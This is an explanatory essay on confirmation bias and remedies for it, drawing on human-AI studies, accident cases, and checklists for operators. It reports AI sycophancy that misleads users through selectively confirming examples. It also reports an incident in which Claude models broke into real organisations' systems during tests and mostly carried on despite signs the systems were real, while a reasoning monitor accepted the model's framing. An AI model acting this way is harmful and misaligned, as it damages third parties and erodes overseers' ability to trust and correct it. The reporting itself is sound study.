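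A debate between two copies of a strong model may help more. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market. About half of the participants began with a mistaken view. One group then read a short debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each defended one statement, and the group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group read a single copy's argument for one statement, which was false half the time, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

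Doubt alone could explain some of the gain from debate, since people who dropped their first answer and guessed would have raised their score from 41% to 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size a score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The participants also had no reason to think that either copy was usually right, so they did not face the supervisor's usual difficulty. Recchia's participants did, because they had to resist an answer with odds of 3 to 1 in its favour.

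### Confirming evidence on request

A supervisor might instead ask an AI assistant for help testing an idea. The risk then is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. An assistant can mislead the supervisor without stating anything false, by choosing examples that fit the idea.

Suppose someone playing Wason's number game thinks the rule is "even numbers rising by two", when it is really "even numbers". They ask an assistant for another set that fits the rule, and get 8, 10, 12. The numbers from 1 to 100 give 117,600 ordered sets of three different even numbers, and only 48 of those rise by two. If the assistant had picked at random from all the sets that fit the real rule, whichever rule that was, 8, 10, 12 would be 2,450 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, which would make it excellent evidence for the user's idea.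 But if the assistant picks only sets that fit the user's stated rule, 8, 10, 12 is equally likely under both rules and is evidence for neither.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves a general version of this. A user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but wrongly assumes that the examples are a fair sample, grows steadily more certain of their first guess. Across many such users, the guesses get no closer to the truth. This happens even if the users have no confirmation bias, because the assistant does the selective search for them.

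The researchers tested this with 557 people and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was "all three numbers must be even". Participants saw 2, 4, 6, stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be right. The assistant then gave them a new set, and they stated and rated a rule again. After one more set, they gave their final answer. Different groups had assistants with different instructions:

| How the assistant chose the sets | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
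| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

An assistant with no special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's ideas. In a fifth group, whose assistant was told to make people feel clever and correct, 11.8% of people found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than flattery.

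Random sets may have worked better than deliberately contrary ones because they ruled out more ideas at once. An assistant trying to disprove "rising by two" might offer 2, 8, 14, which still fits "even numbers rising in equal steps". The difference between contrary and confirming sets (14.1% against 8.4%) could be due to chance, so the comparison with random sets is the clearest result.

The participants' confidence rose by only five to ten points, whereas the ideal user in the proof could become almost certain after a single confirming example. The rise may have been small because their confidence was already high or because they partly allowed for the assistant's habit. Unlike Wason's students, they had no way to propose sets of their own.

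AI models can also search one-sidedly when they work alone. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) had models play rule-discovery games and reports that those relying more on positive tests were less likely to find the rule. As in Wason's task, the designers had chosen rules for which positive tests would rarely show that a guess was too narrow.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

Supervisors learn how far to trust a system partly from its mistakes, so they need to know which mistakes it made. That is harder when several systems contribute to one result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 people playing a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use in defence, and another how many to use in attack. Players made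 up to seven decisions a game, with 30 seconds for each, and saw the final score at the end.

The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored best when they sent them later and a few at a time. The timing of attacks affected scores less, yet after a bad game players often delayed their attacks and left their mistaken approach to defence unchanged.

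Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions because the results came late and two advisers were involved. But every player had two advisers and the same delay, so the experiment can't show that either caused the problem. Players could also watch a running score. The researchers inferred blame from what players changed, but a player might have known that the defence was failing and held back the attack to keep aircraft in reserve. The researchers didn't analyse the questionnaires in which players rated each adviser.

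People who supervise AI agents on long tasks also judge them by signs they see before the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced software developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but a plan can look sound even if the agent won't follow it.

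### When the supervisor shares the premise

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread signs that the systems were real. In the most serious case, other copies of the same model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same outputs without the earlier history. Accident investigators can rarely make a comparison like this. But a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, because the model mostly carried on even when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

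A human supervisor might not have done better, because the people running the tests had the same false belief. Anthropic had explained in July that a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests led it to think the models had no internet access. Such tests often include realistic details, so a supervisor who shared this belief would have expected the surroundings to look real. To notice the error, the supervisor would have needed to see something a simulation was unlikely to produce, such as a complaint from a company outside the test.

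Even then, the supervisor would have to accept that the premise could be wrong. Suppose they think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the system is connected to the internet, and then see three independent signs, each 20 times as likely if it is. The probability should rise to 89%. If they give each sign half its proper weight on a log scale, treating it as only about 4.5 times as likely, the probability rises only to 8%. If they are certain there is no connection, it stays at zero however strong the evidence is.

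Reading an AI system's reasoning may not help a supervisor who knows less than the system. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reads models' reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. The program would have missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they concluded from the models' reasoning that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

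## What helps people notice that their interpretation is wrong?

In Anthropic's tests, copies of the model that had not seen the earlier history were much better at recognising that a system was real. An operator who has blamed the sensor for three minutes can't forget having done so. Most remedies are therefore meant to make the same person look for different evidence or weigh it differently. Others bring in a second person or change what the instruments show.

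### Considering the opposite

The best-known remedy is to have people consider that the opposite might be true. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested it in *Considering the opposite* with two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence on social issues and one on how they test an impression of someone's personality. They either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made that possibility more obvious. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, perhaps because most people think they are already being fair.

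There are several theories of why it works. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, people may split the difference between the two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and so move towards the middle. Neither would help the operator who gave the falling pressure half its proper weight much, because that operator is already near the middle. They put the chance of a sensor fault at 51%, when it should be 27%. To reach 27%, they have to reconsider what the gauge reading means.

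Later tests have had mixed results. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* found that people who had learned to think in opposites were more successful at Wason's number puzzle. The opposite of "equal steps" is "unequal steps", which is the test that Wason's first-year student needed. But *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) found little evidence that considering the opposite made people less one-sided in choosing what to read or in judging it. An appeal to social norms made their choice of reading less one-sided, but no technique made their judgements fairer. That study dealt with political views, which people may defend harder than an operator defends a theory about a sensor.

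A stricter version tells people to look for evidence against their own theory. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What happened and what proves you wrong?* with 293 current and future German police officers, using a real case in which a Dutch court had convicted an innocent man. After giving a first analysis, the officers learned that the man could have reached the park at most seven minutes before the attack ended. Half of them listed ways this new evidence contradicted their analysis, and the other half listed ways it supported their analysis. Both groups then rated his guilt at about 44 out of 100.

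The officers who had looked for contradictions did suggest more next steps that would test a theory. In a real investigation, those steps might have cleared the man, but the experiment ended with the suggestions. The two people who classified the suggestions agreed on only 56% of the ones they both read. There may also have been little bias to remove, since people in a pilot study did not clearly suspect the man more than an unknown attacker.

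*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports limited evidence that considering alternatives helps doctors. In one study it describes, medical students who used a new format for presenting cases offered a wider range of diagnoses, but it is still unknown whether this makes diagnoses more accurate. Lenz and colleagues also warn that a brief but demanding instruction could backfire under time pressure because it adds to the mental load.

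### Teaching people about biases

Norman argues there is little evidence that teaching doctors to recognise particular biases reduces diagnostic errors. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, describes the research as mixed but tending to show a benefit. Both could be right, because Ginsburg refers to many kinds of outcome and Norman only to diagnostic errors. Few studies have tested remedies. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* cites a review of 77 studies of bias in nursing, only five of which tested a remedy.

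The most encouraging result comes from *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019). Business students in Paris spent 80 to 100 minutes playing a detective game that led them into biased decisions and then gave them personal feedback. In a separate class, they had to decide whether a motor-racing team should race despite a risk of engine failure. A graph of past failures showed no clear link with temperature. Students had to compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

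Of the 108 students who had not yet had the training, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. The students picked their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the gap was at least as large among students who trained within three days of the case. In that group, 73% of those who trained after the case chose to race, compared with 48% of those who trained before it.

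Sellier and colleagues attribute the improvement to less one-sided testing, based on the reasons students wrote down. But the trained students were also less confident in their answers, so the game may have just made them more cautious. Withdrawing was the right choice in this case, so greater caution would also lead to the right answer. Testing students on another case, where racing was the right choice, would separate the two explanations.

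Training may help professionals too. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a 40-minute training session to master's students and to people who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government. Both groups showed less confirmation bias on a questionnaire afterwards. But there was no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice or from learning which answers the trainers wanted.

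These results don't contradict Norman, because none of the participants had to diagnose a patient. Training does have one advantage in an emergency, which is that people have spent the time on it beforehand.

### Making the text harder to read

The press article *Difficult-to-read font reduces political polarity, study finds* (2012) covered Hernandez and Preston's idea that a hard-to-read typeface reduces confirmation bias by slowing readers down.

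A 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues seemed to show that a difficult typeface helps people answer trick questions correctly. Among 40 students, 65% of those who read the questions in a difficult typeface got them all right, compared with 10% of the others. *The study that just won't die* (Collins, 2025) reports that researchers then repeated the experiment 16 times, and in the combined data from 7,365 people the typeface made no difference.

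Those experiments tested reasoning rather than attachment to a belief, so they don't directly refute Hernandez and Preston, but they do undermine the idea that hard-to-read type makes people think more carefully. As noted earlier, the effect on bias did not appear with mock jurors and disappeared under a time limit.

### Scoring each item against every explanation

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, designed a more systematic method called the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. An item that fits every hypothesis equally well can't help to choose between them, so the analyst concentrates on items that fit some and not others. Here is a small grid for the leak alarm:

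| Evidence | Sensor is faulty | Pipe is leaking | Does it help to decide? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The alarm light is on | Consistent | Consistent | No |
| The alarm cuts in and out | Consistent | Consistent, if the leak is small | Barely |
| The pressure is falling | Inconsistent | Consistent | Yes, 8 to 1 for a leak |

An operator who reads only about sensors fills in the first column and finds that two of the three items fit. When the operator fills in the second column, they see that those two items are almost no use as evidence.

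Heuer's rule is to prefer the hypothesis with the fewest items of evidence against it. In the grid, that hypothesis is the leak, which is also the likelier explanation under Bayes' rule, at 73%. But the count doesn't reflect how strong each item is, or that three in four of the plant's past alarms were sensor faults. If falling pressure were only twice as likely with a leak as with a sensor fault, the count would still favor the leak, even though a sensor fault would be more likely, at 60%.

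*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) by asking 24 people to judge three explanations for a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Nobody has conclusively established the explosion's cause. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds, and after each round they divided 100 points among the explanations. Half learned ACH and scored each item against all three explanations as they read it. The others scored the items only at the end.

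People rarely misread which way a piece of evidence pointed. They did so in just 14 of 984 ratings. But they gave evidence more weight when it supported an explanation they already favoured. The researchers measured this bias as the correlation between confidence in an explanation after one round and the scores for the next round's evidence:

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.28 (12 people) | 0.36 (12 people) |
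| No experience as intelligence analysts | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Experienced intelligence analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) seems to have helped the novices a great deal but not the experienced analysts at all, although Heuer designed it for analysts. It also did not clearly change how firmly people held on to the explanation they favoured after the first round.

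Even the benefit for novices is uncertain. The comparison involves 12 people, and the statistical test treated nine measurements from each person as independent. The novices without ACH also scored the evidence after reaching their conclusions, which could have strengthened the correlation. Cheikes and colleagues checked for this problem only among the experienced analysts and found no sign of it there.

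Later trials also failed to show a benefit from Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 50 intelligence analysts, in which those who used ACH were no more accurate than the others and were less consistent. In another trial, with 191 law students, both groups already preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was little bias for ACH to reduce.

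Dhami and colleagues then gave 161 university staff and students grids that were already filled in. The usual grid did not stop people from relying only on supporting evidence, but a grid with a row for each hypothesis made this less common. That change might be an easy way to help analysts who have to add up a lot of evidence. The operator's difficulty is remembering to fill in the second column, which comes before any adding up.

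### Asking someone who has not heard the diagnosis

A colleague who has just arrived has no earlier statement to defend and has not grown used to the warning signs. That may be how a newcomer at Three Mile Island came to suspect the valve, after others had spent two hours getting used to a hot pipe. The advantage shrinks if someone first gives the newcomer the existing explanation, such as "it's the sensor again".

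Suppose a colleague who sees only the readings correctly identifies 80% of sensor faults and 80% of leaks. A colleague who has heard the diagnosis agrees with it in 95% of sensor faults, but also in 80% of leaks. The operator starts at 75% for a sensor fault:

| | Colleague has not heard the diagnosis | Colleague has heard it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a sensor fault if the colleague agrees | 92% | 78% |
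| Probability of a sensor fault if the colleague disagrees | 43% | 43% |
| Share of leaks in which the colleague objects | 80% | 20% |

With these invented numbers, an objection is worth just as much from either colleague. But the one who has heard the diagnosis stays silent in most of the cases where an objection is needed. It therefore makes sense to ask "what do you make of these readings?" before mentioning the sensor. (A newcomer may also lack information that matters, such as the fact that the pump really has been erratic all week.)

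Dutch police now use a formal "devil's advocate" procedure, in which an investigator from outside the team examines its theory and the alternatives it has rejected. The authorities introduced it after the wrongful conviction that Lenz and colleagues used in their experiment. Lenz and colleagues report some evidence that the procedure encourages critical thinking, but the effects are subtle and depend on how open the team's leader is to criticism. The review takes place alongside an investigation, so we can learn little from it about emergencies that last minutes.

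In crew resource management training, airlines teach crews to speak up and question one another. Kegworth shows why this is needed, since nobody who saw signs of fire from the left engine told the pilots. The training's effect on accidents is hard to measure because accidents are rare and airlines have changed much else at the same time. After the Potomac collision, the NTSB recommended yearly training for all air traffic controllers in spotting threats, communicating clearly and assertively, and making decisions under stress. It based the recommendation on an accident investigation rather than a trial of the training.

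Speaking up is not enough if nobody has to respond, as the "possible COMAIR" warning on the Vincennes showed. A procedure could require one check before the team dismisses an objection, though this suggestion is based on judgement.

### Displays that make the conflict obvious

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Admiral Crowe recommended that the Navy look at ways to show on a ship's large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Someone who sees only the current altitude has to remember the previous one and subtract to notice a descent. An arrow on the screen would show the descent without requiring memory, subtraction or a colleague's report.

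The chemical plant could similarly put a graph of the pressure beside the leak alarm, so that an operator who looks at one sees the other. That would help with selective search but less with selective weighting, since an operator can see the pressure falling and still blame the pump.

After the Potomac collision, the NTSB proposed an audible warning for pilots based on ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. The NTSB (2026) simulated such a system and found that the jet's pilots would have heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision. A second alert would have followed 24 seconds later. The simulation did not establish what the busy pilots would have done in response.

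The jet's existing system warned its pilots of nearby traffic. But according to Bramble, official guidance did not allow them to manoeuvre on that warning alone, and at such a low altitude the system does not give its stronger warning, which tells pilots how to avoid a collision.

The helicopter's pilots, whose expectations the investigators blamed, carried tablets that could display traffic. Bramble says pilots strapped these to their thighs and rarely looked at them on low routes. The tablets' audio was not connected to the intercom, so the crew probably could not have heard an alert. The controller had asked whether they had the jet in sight without giving its direction or distance, so the instructor could sincerely say yes while looking at the wrong aircraft. An alert that included a direction would have been harder to match to the wrong lights.

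The NTSB has recommended ADS-B In since 2008. In November 2026, congressional leaders agreed in principle to require it in crowded airspace, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The requirement is not yet law, and Walsh (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that the rules for military aircraft are still under negotiation.

An audible alert can also fail to make people question their interpretation. The operator in the chemical plant dismisses the leak alarm because most such alarms are false. Alerts are more useful when they are rarely wrong, or when they include a detail that the current explanation can't easily account for.

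### AI advice that comes second

Someone who sees an AI system's answer first may never form a view of their own. *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026) therefore proposes that pathologists record their own assessment before the software reveals its answer. Casu, the chief medical officer of a company that develops AI for pathology, calls this a "plausible strategy" but doesn't cite a trial of it.

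Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's preserves any disagreement between the two, which is a useful warning. Recording it could also do harm, because people in the experiments described earlier gave later evidence less weight once they had stated a choice. A rough probability, such as "75% sensor fault", might commit the operator less than a verdict would.

Casu also suggests that software should prompt people to check again when they disagree with it. In the earlier example, where the operator and the program are each right about 80% of alarms and share half of their mistakes, they disagree on 20% of alarms. Prompts on those alarms would flag half of the operator's mistakes but miss the half that the program shares, which are the cases of false confirmation. To catch those, the software could require the pressure reading before anyone can dismiss a leak alarm, whether or not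 the operator and the program agree.

More evidence supports telling people when the AI is unsure. In Rastogi's experiment, this made people somewhat better at catching the AI's mistakes, even with 25 seconds for each case. In Recchia's first study, showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but such arguments take time to read.

### The cost of each remedy in time

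Some of these times are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Time needed | Tested under a deadline? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Considering the opposite | Seconds to minutes | No test known |
| Teaching about biases | 40 to 100 minutes, in advance | No test known |
| Hard-to-read text | Slower reading | Yes, and the benefit disappeared |
| ACH | Up to two hours for 60 items, perhaps a minute for three | No test known |
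| Devil's advocate from outside the team | Probably hours or days | No test known |
| Colleague who has not heard the diagnosis | Under a minute if someone is nearby | No test known |
| Crew training | Hours, in advance | Not for this bias, as far as is known |
| Trend display or audible alert | Almost none | Only a simulation of when alerts would sound |
| Recording a judgement before AI advice | A few seconds | No test known |
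| Prompt for a second look | Seconds to minutes | No test known |
| Showing that the AI is unsure | Almost none | Yes, with a modest benefit when the AI was wrong |

### With one minute to decide

An operator with a minute left can't draw up a full grid, but can still ask its most useful question:

| Seconds | Step | For the leak alarm | What the step rests on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 | Name the current explanation and one specific rival | Faulty sensor or leaking pipe | Evidence: people asked more diagnostic questions when they had a named alternative |
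| 10–20 | Ask which reading would differ if the rival were true | Pressure | Evidence: people chose good questions when they knew what both explanations predicted |
| 20–25 | Decide in advance which result would change the plan | Falling pressure | Judgement: this should make the result harder to explain away |
| 25–45 | Read the instrument directly, or ask a colleague who has not heard the diagnosis to read it out | Pressure gauge | Judgement, drawn from cases such as the Vincennes |
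| 45–60 | Choose the action with the smaller expected loss | Close the valves if a missed leak would be much worse than a lost day | Arithmetic, using the operator's own estimate of each cost |

The evidence for the first two steps comes from laboratory tasks, not emergencies, and no experiment has tested the whole sequence. An operator with only ten seconds should skip to checking the pressure gauge.
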